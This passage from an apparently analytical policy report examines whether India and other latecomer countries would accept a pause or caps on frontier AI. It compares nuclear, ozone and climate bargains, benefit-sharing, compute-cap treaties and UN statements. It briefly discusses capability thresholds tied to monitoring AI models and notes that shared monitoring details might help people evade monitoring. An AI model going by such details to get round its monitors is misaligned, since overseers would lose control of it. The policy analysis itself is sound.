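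The invented example supports him, since the gap is largest, at 90 points, when the latecomer stops alone. The World Bank's survey of businesses also supports his worry about diffusion. Indian firms use AI less than American ones, although firms in Kenya and Nigeria report rates close to those of American firms. The firms that don't use AI mostly blame cost and a lack of knowledge, which suggests that cheap loans and good advice would do more to spread AI than lighter safety rules would.

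But Venkatesan's argument applies to restraint by India alone, which hardly anyone proposes, and not to a pause in California. It is also weaker against rules for products sold in India, such as the pre-launch tests that officials are considering, because foreign suppliers would have to pass them too. Jaspreet Bindra, who wanted published criteria for access to American models, suggests a workable compromise. He would let general use of AI spread freely but slow it in hiring, credit, welfare, health care and workplace surveillance, where a mistake can do lasting harm.

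Sridhar Vembu, a co-founder of the software company Zoho, thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely and that India shouldn't wait for one. According to Kumari, he wants the country to stay out of the rivalry between the United States and China and to invest in basic research across many fields, without trying to match the tens of billions of dollars that frontier models cost.

Vembu's forecast looks sound given American opposition, and his advice holds even if he is wrong. By continuing to work, a latecomer ends up 60 points behind instead of 90 if the leaders don't pause, and 45 behind instead of 75 if they pause for a year. But this gives India no reason to oppose a pause by others. Kumari notes that India could use a slower period to add computing capacity and build models for its own needs. The IT ministry left that possibility open when it saw no reason to pause Indian research.

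The same reasoning becomes dangerous as a latecomer nears the frontier. A country 45 points behind can keep advancing without disrupting any agreement, but one 5 points behind will soon be building the models the pause was meant to delay, and the leaders will then have little reason to keep waiting.

### Defence without the best model

Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, goes further than Vembu. He told a start-up conference that India should speed up AI development and build a domestic "defence layer" at the same time, because rogue actors could use AI as a weapon. Kumar has an interest in this proposal, since Sarvam would hope to supply part of the defence, but India's long wait for Mythos gives his argument some force.

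This doesn't mean India has to train larger models. Much of cyberdefence is patching old software, watching networks, keeping backups and having people on call for attacks. CERT-In started its own search for flaws using models that were already available. A trillion-parameter Indian model would help if it were good at finding flaws in code, but Sarvam would have to train and test it for that.

A frontier pause would probably make Pratyush Kumar's defence layer easier to build. Attackers would gain new abilities more slowly, while Indian engineers could keep repairing systems with their existing tools. A pause would help less against criminals who use stolen or open-weight models, because those models would keep improving until they caught up with the paused frontier.

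### A pause with conditions

Mithun MK made the fullest Indian case for a pause in The Pioneer on 14 September. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, had just met in New Delhi. In their declaration, they called for access to AI and for safety, but not for restraint at the frontier. MK thought this was a missed opportunity. He wanted India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary pacing agreement with a fixed review date.

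Under his plan, independent evaluators would work inside frontier companies and see their training systems, safety practices and incident reports. Governments would agree on levels of capability that trigger more testing or a temporary halt. In return, India would ask for wider access to AI, computing for public purposes and systems in local languages. Without these, MK warned, a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

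That warning applies more to a universal halt than to his own proposal. If the triggers are high levels of capability, Indian developers are far below them and could carry on, so the gap would narrow. His conditions are still useful, because a company in Pune that depends on open-weight models would stop receiving better ones soon after frontier development stopped, and guaranteed access to computing would help it make progress by itself.

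Verification is the weakest part of the plan. Evaluators inside a laboratory can check the training runs they know about, but they can't rule out a secret run in another building or country. Governments would need records of where large numbers of chips are, and China and the United States would each have to let outsiders check them. The triggers would also depend on tests that few governments can run yet.

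The fixed review date would protect latecomers as well as the leaders. In the simple version of the example, a latecomer that gains 10 points a year catches up with a stalled frontier after four and a half years. From then on, a pause with no end date would hold the latecomer back too, just as it became able to compete.

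## On what terms have latecomers accepted limits on a technology?

MK wanted India to support a pause in exchange for better access to AI. India has accepted some bargains of this kind and refused others. It never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it joined the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals once rich countries agreed to pay for the change. Its record gives some idea of which AI proposals a latecomer might accept.

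### A treaty with a cut-off date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. All other members agree not to have them and accept inspections. In return they get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of good-faith negotiations on disarmament, with no deadline. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a country without nuclear weapons.

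Singh (1998) defended India's refusal in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, a few months after the country had tested five more devices. Jaswant Singh was then an adviser to the prime minister and soon became foreign minister. He recalled that India had called for a test ban in 1954 and a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965, and had held back from further tests for 24 years after 1974. He saw 1995 as the turning point, when the members extended the NPT indefinitely. The treaty had originally run for 25 years, so a country outside it could hope for better terms. After the extension, the division between nuclear haves and have-nots looked permanent, and he called it "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

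Critics doubted that this was the real reason. A writer in Himal Southasian argued that India was safer in 1998 than a decade earlier, and that "principled" arguments had nothing to do with the tests. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributed the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the country needed the bomb for its security, and to a public desire for recognition. Singh himself called national security India's "lone touchstone" and devoted much of his article to China's nuclear help for Pakistan.

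But India's conduct elsewhere supports part of his case. It was an original party to the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which impose the same ban on everyone. Under the chemical convention, India had to declare a stockpile of mustard agent and destroy it under inspection, which it finished doing in 2009. So India was willing to accept a universal rule even when it meant giving up weapons it already had, though it might not have been if chemical weapons had mattered as much to its defence as nuclear ones.

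### From supplier controls to the 2008 waiver

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell. From 1992, the group refused to supply reactors and fuel to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection, except the five that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states.

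The United States had contracted to supply fuel to the Tarapur nuclear power station, near Mumbai, until 1993. In 1978 Congress passed a law that made such exports conditional on full inspections, and American deliveries stopped soon afterwards. France took over the supply in 1982. Indian officials still cite Tarapur as a lesson that foreign guarantees are unreliable.

India kept its nuclear industry going. It finished a reactor in Rajasthan that Canada had abandoned and developed the design into its own series. But the reactors were small, and by 2008 a uranium shortage had left the fleet running at roughly half capacity. Nuclear power supplied only about 3% of the country's electricity.

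Relations with Washington improved slowly. After the 1998 tests, Singh held two years of talks with Strobe Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state. In the memoir chapter posted by Brookings (2016), Talbott wrote that a successful dialogue doesn't necessarily change the participants' minds. India did not sign the test-ban treaty that Talbott wanted it to join, but the talks helped make a different bargain possible later.

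In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade. India separated its civilian sites from its military ones and continued its voluntary halt on testing. It kept its weapons and chose which reactors to put under inspection, a total of 14 out of 22 by 2014. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a waiver from its export rule.

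India's nuclear waiver came after 34 years of expensive electricity and lost trade, which an Indian official could overlook in concluding that refusing limits, building and waiting for an exception is a good strategy. The waiver also depended a good deal on events India didn't control, especially Washington's wish for a counterweight to China. And it did not make India an equal, since China has blocked its application to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016.

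### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. India used far less than that, but both India and China stayed out. They had a strong bargaining position because hundreds of millions of new CFC-filled refrigerators would have undone much of what rich countries achieved.

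In 1990 Indian and Chinese delegates drafted an agreement that combined the ten-year delay with money and access to substitute technology. The treaty's members adopted most of it in London that June. The amendment, reproduced in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), added the "developmental needs of developing countries" to the preamble and created a Multilateral Fund. The fund started with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries, mainly China and India, joined.

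The fund pays the "agreed incremental cost" of complying:

grant = cost of the ozone-safe option − cost of the option the firm would otherwise have chosen

If a refrigerator maker would have spent $10 million on a new production line anyway, and a line without CFCs costs $13 million, the fund pays the extra $3 million. This covers the cost of complying with the rule without subsidising the rest of the line.

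Developing countries also gained more power. Donors and recipients each hold seven seats on the fund's executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of both groups. The London meeting made a similar change to the rule for tightening the controls. The required two-thirds majority used to have to represent at least half of all consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries. It now must include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. A developing country can also notify the other members that it can't comply because money or technology hasn't arrived, and they cannot start non-compliance procedures against it until they have considered the case.

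There was a penalty for staying out as well, since members stopped trading CFCs with non-members. India joined in June 1992.

The bargain soon drew complaints. According to Down To Earth's *The phase continues*, industrialised countries could keep 10% of their CFC capacity after 1995, mostly to supply developing countries during the grace period. A diplomat objected that negotiators had forgotten India's four producers, which also exported. India Environment Portal's *The phase continues*, another copy of the article, adds that the industrialised countries later got this quota raised to 15%, and that several of them wanted to shorten the grace period. The fund was also short of money, though India expected about $2 billion from it.

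UNEP's page for India now lists about $345 million, roughly a sixth of that expectation. Either the early estimate was much too high or Indian firms bore more of the cost than they had hoped. The money was still enough for the main task, which was ending India's CFC production. The fund agreed to pay $82 million for the closure, and the producers stopped in August 2008, more than a year before the deadline. They could do so because other refrigerants already existed and were only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

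### Different duties in the climate talks

India's position in climate negotiations rests on "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle in the 1992 UN climate convention. Under this principle, every country has a duty to limit warming, but those that industrialised first should cut their emissions first and help pay for others to do the same, because they caused most of the problem and have more money. Chang makes a similar complaint about standards that the leading countries did not meet at the same stage of development.

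The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle through a fixed list of countries, with binding targets for industrialised countries and none for India or China. The US Senate had voted 95–0 that summer against any agreement that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The list didn't adjust as some countries grew at 10% a year, so China was still exempt when it became the world's largest emitter around 2006.

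Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own emissions target. India gave up its exemption from targets on these terms, which let it choose its own pace. It later pledged to reach net zero emissions by 2070, twenty years later than most rich countries.

Climate finance arrived less reliably than money for the ozone fund. Rich countries had promised $100 billion a year by 2020 but first reached that amount in 2022, by the OECD's count, and loans made up much of the total. At the 2024 climate talks in Baku, the chair declared that a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035 had been adopted before India could object, and India's delegate called the document an optical illusion.

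### The supercomputer and the rocket engine

Outright denial of technology gets more credit in India than it probably deserves. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell a powerful Cray supercomputer to the Indian Institute of Science, though it agreed to sell a smaller one for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it three years to build a supercomputer. The centre completed PARAM 8000 in 1991 by linking many cheap processors instead of copying Cray's design.

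The denial clearly brought the project funding and a deadline, but it doesn't explain the skills or the parts. India's National Aerospace Laboratories had a parallel computer running by 1986. The project succeeded because India could still buy PARAM's most important component, its processors, from a British company.

In 1991 India's space agency ordered cryogenic rocket engines, which burn hydrogen and oxygen kept liquid at very low temperatures, and the technology to make them from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The United States said the deal broke the rules of a group of missile suppliers and imposed sanctions on both agencies in 1992. The safety argument was weak, because such engines take too long to fuel to be of much use in a missile. Russia cancelled the technology transfer in 1993 but still sold India finished engines.

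India first launched a satellite with one of its own cryogenic engines in January 2014, after a failure in 2010. The engine's design closely followed the Russian one. India has since designed and built a larger engine, which it used to launch its Moon missions. Being denied the technology gave India a reason to learn all of it, but it might have had a working engine years earlier if the original contract had gone ahead.

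These two successes are also a biased sample, much like the one Irwin criticised in Chang's history. Foreign manufacturers have long refused to share the hardest parts of jet-engine production with India. India's fighter engine, Kaveri, has been in development since the 1980s but has never produced enough thrust for the aircraft it was meant to power, which still uses American engines.

### What separated acceptance from refusal

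The table compares the terms India faced.

| Limit and India's response | Payment | Time to adjust | Same final rule for all? | Substitute | Share in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT: refused | Civilian nuclear help | None | No | None for deterrence | No way to join the five |
| Chemical weapons ban: joined | None | About ten years | Yes | Other weapons | Equal vote |
| Ozone rules after 1990: joined | Incremental costs | Ten years | Yes | New refrigerants | Majority of developing countries needed |
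| Paris Agreement: joined | Promised, often late | India sets its own pace | All set targets | Solar and wind power | Consensus |
| 2008 waiver: accepted inspections | Fuel and reactor trade | Eight years | No | Uninspected sites kept for weapons | No seat in the suppliers' group |

A path to equal status seems to have mattered more than money, since India joined the chemical weapons ban without payment. The 2008 waiver is an exception, because India accepted an unequal status once it could keep its nuclear weapons. A latecomer may therefore also accept a rule that favors other countries if the rule doesn't threaten its main interest. The five cases differ in too many ways to establish which term was decisive.

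Whether substitutes existed explains much of the difference in how latecomers responded to limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and on nuclear weapons. Indian families got refrigerators that worked as well as the old ones, but no other weapon would have given China the same deterrent. A limit on frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case because, although older models can do a lot of useful work, there is no equally capable alternative without the dangerous abilities.

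AI also changes too quickly for a grace period measured in years. If the training compute of the largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows about 90-fold in three years and more than 3 million-fold in ten. A ten-year exemption would either expire after the rule had become obsolete or let a latecomer build models far more capable than any the leaders had when the rule began. It would make more sense to exempt latecomers up to a stated level of capability.

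India's bargaining position also differs from the one it had on ozone, when its future refrigerators threatened the ozone layer and so gave it leverage. Its AI models could not yet undermine a pause in frontier development. It has more influence through its market and its data centres, because a serious limit on training would have to cover every large group of chips, wherever it is.

### Benefit-sharing

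*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things AI leaders could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the profits. Sharing profits is the most flexible option, since a government can spend the money on chips, clinics or anything else. It also spreads the least danger, unless the recipient uses the money to build a risky model.

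Access alone can be expensive. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a month of moderate use of an advanced model, then about $18, equalled 9% of monthly income per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But prices have been falling quickly, so markets may make access much more affordable without a treaty.

The promises are hard to believe. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023, and that nobody can enforce such a pledge the way a court enforces a contract. Companies' promises are no more dependable. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI developers would commit in advance to giving away part of any enormous profits. OpenAI had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and gave the excess to a non-profit, but it abandoned the cap in 2025.

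A fund on the ozone model would be easier to trust, because members would agree on which costs are eligible and recipients would share control of the money. It would fit threshold duties well and could pay for testing and security at latecomers' laboratories. At the $5 million a year assumed earlier for each developer, ten developers would need $50 million a year, less than the $80 million a year that the ozone fund could spend in its first three years.

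Compensation of this kind would not suit a cap on AI capability. Officials can calculate the extra cost to a factory of replacing CFCs with another refrigerant. A laboratory forbidden to train a better model has no substitute to buy, and its loss depends on what that model might have earned. Paying laboratories not to train models would also encourage false claims. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in India and China earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits could be worth more than the refrigerant, so owners had a reason to produce more of the by-product.

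Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who benefits from AI. A country may have to take sides to get help. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, combine redistribution and technology transfer with measures meant to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. That is the right combination, but a recipient would still want to know who decides which capabilities are dangerous.

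### Shared computing

A latecomer that receives computing time can train its own models and engineers, which does more to address Amsden's point about learning than money or access to a chatbot would. The need is clear from Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*, which reports that about 75% of the 23 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States.

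Middle powers could pool their resources. A memo presented by the Paris Peace Forum counts more than €20 billion of planned European capacity and argues that a group of "bridge powers" can still afford frontier training, though not for much longer. An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), went further and called for one international laboratory, possibly led by the United States and China, that would share its benefits among member states.

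How far a latecomer can rely on shared computing depends on who owns it. A supplier that lends time on its own machines can stop at any moment. Part-ownership of a centre, with a written right to a share of its computing time, would be harder to take away, especially if the centre were in neutral territory. Research posts might be shared less equally, because the MAGIC proposal would select researchers by expertise and security checks as well as by nationality.

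Shared computing is safer than handing out chips, because the operator can monitor how people use it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify customers' workloads to detect training runs that might produce a high-risk model. They also warn that more competitors at the frontier could mean more pressure to skip tests. That concern is small for a pool that helps a university in Nairobi train a medical model, but larger for the bridge powers' plan, whose purpose is to add another developer at the frontier.

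### Duties that rise with capability

A rule that adds duties as models become more capable can treat latecomers differently without naming any country. The compute thresholds already do this crudely. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a version for the whole industry, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

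OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower score is better. The test costs little to run, so an Indian institute could check a model itself if the developer provided the probabilities. But scores can be compared only if the models are tested on the same text, divided into tokens the same way, and a developer can improve its score by training the model on the test text.

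A latecomer would gain room to catch up, because the leaders would have to stop at the first threshold long before Sarvam reached it. Everyone would eventually face the same limits, without a cut-off date like the NPT's or a list of countries like Kyoto's. The weak point is that latecomers might have no say in setting those limits. OpenAI addressed its proposal to other leading developers, and India might reach a threshold in 2030 that five American and Chinese companies had negotiated without it.

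The proposal is also voluntary. OpenAI admitted that its own pause in September had weakened its competitive position and gave this as a reason for common standards. A company under pressure from rivals could drop its promise, so latecomers shouldn't count on the leaders waiting for them.

Safeguards could play the same part as new refrigerants did in the ozone bargain. If the leaders developed good monitoring methods and gave them away, later developers could cross the same threshold at a much lower cost. Sharing these methods would be less dangerous than sharing models, though some details might help people evade the monitoring.

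### Guaranteed access to models

For a country that mostly uses AI, a firm promise of supply may be worth more than a share of profits. In June, the Indian government said that the United States had pledged continued access after the restrictions on Anthropic's models (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). This was only an assurance, whereas Indian fuel buyers had held a contract for Tarapur. At the December summit in New Delhi, the China scholar Olaf Schulz said that uncertainty over frontier models had weakened both European and Indian trust in the United States, according to Business Standard.

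In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) ask the G7, a group of rich democracies, to establish enforceable guarantees of access to computing, data, models and platforms. Their team includes researchers from Brazil, South Africa and Carnegie India, but India is not a G7 member, so it would depend on a guarantee it had no vote on.

In the 2008 nuclear deal, Indian negotiators asked for more than a promise of fuel because of Tarapur. Washington agreed to support a strategic fuel reserve in India and, if supplies stopped, to work with Russia, France and Britain to restore them. An equivalent guarantee for AI would be a sealed copy of a model on Indian soil that officials could use during a cut-off, and a second supplier.

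A stored copy is also the riskiest form of access, because a thief could take it and the developer could not withdraw it if someone found a dangerous flaw. Access over the internet lets the supplier block misuse, but it also lets the supplier switch the model off. A reasonable compromise might be to store an older model as a backup and provide the newest one remotely.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests rewarding countries that join agreements on stricter regulation with access to safe AI systems. This gives latecomers a reason to sign, but the supplier could also use that access to pressure them. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main risks of benefit-sharing. That risk would be lower if the agreement listed the breaches that would end access and let countries appeal to someone other than the supplier.

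India has meanwhile accepted some duties as a member of a group of supplier countries. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other countries. According to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*, the signatories will protect sensitive AI technology from illicit transfer and from hostile buyers. India has equal standing with the other signatories, as it did when it joined the missile suppliers' group in 2016. The declaration does not state how many chips India will get.

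### A cap on training

The most demanding proposals would forbid large training runs everywhere. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on runs that use more than an agreed amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods.

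The draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring and could use only approved methods. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be limited separately to 10^23 FLOP. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by about two thirds each year.

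These limits would affect much of India's AI industry. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, which used about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, would have needed approval. Its planned trillion-parameter model would be six to 19 times over the limit. Even the average project in the IndiaAI Mission has received about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough for a training run that would need approval.

The draft also puts any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. On the earlier assumptions, 16 such chips would take

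10^22 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 million seconds

or about 18 days, to reach the level at which monitoring starts, and nearly five years to reach the ban. A university department could keep a small cluster without inspectors, but hardly any start-up that trains language models could.

Members would get protection from a catastrophe, continued use of existing AI, and possibly security and access to AI infrastructure. Scher and colleagues say little about how large these benefits would be and propose no fund like the ozone treaty's. The United States and China would also have to stop training models above the compute limit, which is a large improvement on the NPT. But because existing models could stay in use, American companies could keep selling models trained with hundreds of times the permitted compute while nobody in India could train a rival. This would entrench the leaders unless they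 shared those models on good terms.

The two leaders would also be the only initial members of the treaty's executive council, where each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful countries to join the council later, and they argue that a small group can respond faster. Speed matters if someone is about to break the ban, but it matters less for setting the thresholds or deciding when to lift them. Using the ozone treaty's separate majorities for those decisions would give latecomers a real share of power.

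The halt could last decades. The proposed condition for ending it is that researchers have a long record of solving safety problems and broadly agree that their methods work. A latecomer would need to help judge that evidence. Otherwise it could face a restriction with no end date, which was Jaswant Singh's complaint about the extended NPT. The latecomer would also want a place in any international project that later built more advanced AI.

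A cap would spread less danger than any of the other proposals, and it might be the only adequate one if its proponents are right about superintelligence. But latecomers may not believe the promises made under it. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips, and members could impose sanctions on them or disrupt their projects. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, describes a milder form of pressure in which certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, much as ozone treaty members stopped trading CFCs with outsiders.

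India did not sign even a much weaker commitment in September 2026, a statement by 20 countries and the EU calling for human control and common safety standards, as The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* noted. If the United States and China agreed on a cap, India would have little chance of repeating its nuclear strategy of staying out and building at home. It could run reactors of a 1960s design for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years and it can't yet make its own. It would do better to negotiate for votes, computing and an exit procedure before the two countries settled the text, as it and China did before the London meeting in 1990.

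## Is the resistance economic rather than cultural?

India joined the ozone treaty once rich countries agreed to pay, and it stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the terms of a rule matter to it. But latecomers may object to limits on AI for other reasons. Some societies may fear new technology less than others, officials may remember old embargoes, and diplomats may say what an audience in the developing world likes to hear. The Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the UN General Assembly counted 128 delegations that raised AI there in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, The Straits Times reported. Their statements make it possible to compare these explanations.

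### Five explanations and how each could fail

The cultural explanation usually starts with Asia. In 2018 Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, wrote in *Wired* that Japan's Shinto tradition, in which spirits can inhabit objects, had made Japanese people more willing than Westerners to accept robots. Extended to governments, the argument is that a country's AI policy follows from its inherited attitude to technology and risk.

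Michael Kratsios of the White House made the economic case in New Delhi, saying that a focus on safety entrenches incumbents. In September, sources in India's IT ministry said that India had no reason to pause because it wasn't at the frontier. S. Jaishankar, the external affairs minister, often speaks of past export controls. Critics have suspected that diplomacy explains India's position more than principle does since at least the 1998 nuclear tests, when they thought Delhi's complaints about unequal treaties were a cover for other motives.

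| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Countries with similar traditions take similar positions and change them slowly | Close cultural neighbours disagree, or a government changes its mind within weeks |
| Economic position | A state resists rules that cost its own firms or users, and accepts rules that mostly bind foreigners or come with payment | A state refuses a rule that costs it little, even with compensation |
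| Distance from the frontier | Countries whose developers are about to reach a threshold object most | A country with no large models leads the opposition |
| Memory of denial | Countries once refused nuclear, space or computing technology object most, especially to access controls | Countries with that history accept controls, or countries without it object just as much |
| Diplomatic advantage | A state's position varies with the audience, and it prefers rules it helped write | A state keeps to an unpopular position in every forum |

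The economic explanation needs the most care because almost any behaviour can be called self-interested after the fact. We can test it only if we first work out who would bear the economic cost of a given rule.

### What governments said in September

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements by eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate pre-emptively and offered limited liability to companies that use AI agents. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted every state to have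 the chance to shape the rules. Jaishankar said each nation has the right to develop its own models in line with its own goals.

The two leading countries spoke at the Security Council. According to dpa-AFX, Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structures". Fu Cong, China's ambassador, attacked major powers that keep their edge through monopoly and press other countries to use their technology. He also said tech giants should accept legal regulation and public oversight.

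| Government | What it rejected | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Pacing that turns into gatekeeping | A slower frontier, if access stays open |
| Nigeria | A policy led by fear | AI for health care, schools and farms |
| Argentina | Pre-emptive regulation | Limited liability and tax incentives |
| Barbados | Rules written by a few states | A say for every state |
| India | Outside limits on national AI choices | Its own models, and AI partnerships with the Global South |
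| China | Technological monopoly and closed blocs | Open-source AI and wider cooperation |
| United States | A pause and any global governance | Continued American leadership |

Only Argentina and the United States objected to regulation itself. Nigeria objected to the tone of the debate, so it is unclear how it would vote on a testing requirement. The others mostly objected to being excluded from the technology or from writing the rules.

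Poorer countries also made economic requests in their speeches. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, backed a fund for building AI capacity and linked AI infrastructure to its minerals. South Africa made a similar link and wanted more of the processing done in Africa. These governments want a better price for what they sell, and they would make much the same demands in a debate about electric cars.

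Neighbours disagreed in ways that culture doesn't easily explain. India and Pakistan were one country under British rule until 1947 and still share languages, films and much of their administrative tradition. Pakistan was willing to consider a slower frontier, while Indian officials had just said they saw no reason to pause. A more formal test uses the work of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who surveyed IBM employees around 1970 and scored countries on "uncertainty avoidance", roughly how uneasy people are with ambiguous situations. Türkiye scores 85 and Argentina 86, but President Erdoğan called for a UN convention on AI the day before Milei argued against regulation. If culture explained the resistance, countries with such similar scores should have taken similar positions, though this is a weak test because the scores are old and describe office workers.

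The memory of being denied technology explains the resistance a little better. Pakistan has faced nuclear sanctions too, and its position on AI has been consistent. In September 2025 its defence minister said that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. In November 2026 its delegate again asked for developing countries to have a part in developing AI, and also demanded that humans keep control of nuclear weapons (Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026)). But Nigeria, which has no comparable history of embargoes, used much sharper language than Pakistan.

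### Who signed the Finland–Norway appeal

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks for more than the New Delhi Declaration did. The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They don't ask for a pause, a cap or a compute threshold.

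Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Fifteen of the countries are rich, and the other five are Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and Moldova. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing.

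Every country on the list is a latecomer. The states that most wanted mandatory testing of frontier models don't build any, and the two that do stayed away. The view that being behind makes a government resist safety rules does not easily explain this list. The economic explanation can, if it takes into account who would bear the cost. A testing duty on the largest models would fall on a handful of American and Chinese companies, while Kenyans and Norwegians would share the benefit.

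The signatories also included the usual objection in the text. They want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and they ask that all regions get access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The governments of Singapore and Türkiye both signed the text, although the two countries are at opposite ends of Hofstede's scale, at 8 and 85.

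Kenya and Nigeria are harder for the economic explanation. Both are English-speaking African countries with young populations, modest incomes and no large models of their own. William Ruto signed the appeal, and three days later Shettima complained of paranoia. The cost of a testing duty would be about the same to each, so something else separated them, perhaps only what their leaders wanted to be known for that week. (Ruto also co-signed a broader declaration on multilateralism at the time, so he may have been in a signing mood.)

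The initiative has since attracted more interest. Leaders from 31 countries, including Romania, joined an online follow-up on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Attending a meeting is an even smaller commitment than signing a statement, so the larger number isn't evidence that support for mandatory testing has grown by half.

### BRICS and the right to develop AI

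The BRICS countries reached a common position on access before the current alarm about frontier models. At their July 2025 summit in Brazil, the leaders declared that all countries, whatever their stage of development, have the right to benefit from, develop and use AI, as D'Auria reported. Under India's chairmanship in May 2026, their foreign ministers again asked for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). In INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), their science academies gave the reason that AI capability is concentrated in a few countries and firms.

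According to MK, the leaders' declaration of September 2026 recognised risks but treated safety as one desirable outcome among several. Xi Jinping proposed cooperation on open-source AI and large language models at the summit. The offer is generous to members who need models, and it would also spread Chinese ones.

Brazil, Russia, India, China, Ethiopia and Iran have little culture in common, but their governments were all able to agree to a right to develop AI. They all have limited access to American technology, either because they can't afford it or because the US government won't allow its sale to them. This mildly favours an economic or political explanation over a cultural one. The evidence is weak because diplomats word such agreements so that every government can accept them.

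BRICS membership also didn't determine whether a government signed the Finland–Norway appeal. South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, both members, signed it within days of the New Delhi summit. Their leaders evidently saw no conflict between a right to develop AI and a duty to test the most powerful models.

### The same argument in Paris

The entrenchment argument is not confined to Asia or former colonies; it has also been made in France. In June 2023 more than 150 European executives warned in an open letter that the EU's draft AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. That autumn the French start-up Mistral, then a few months old, campaigned against the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate the safety of products and not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital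 minister who advised Mistral and held a stake in it, said that the Act could kill the company.

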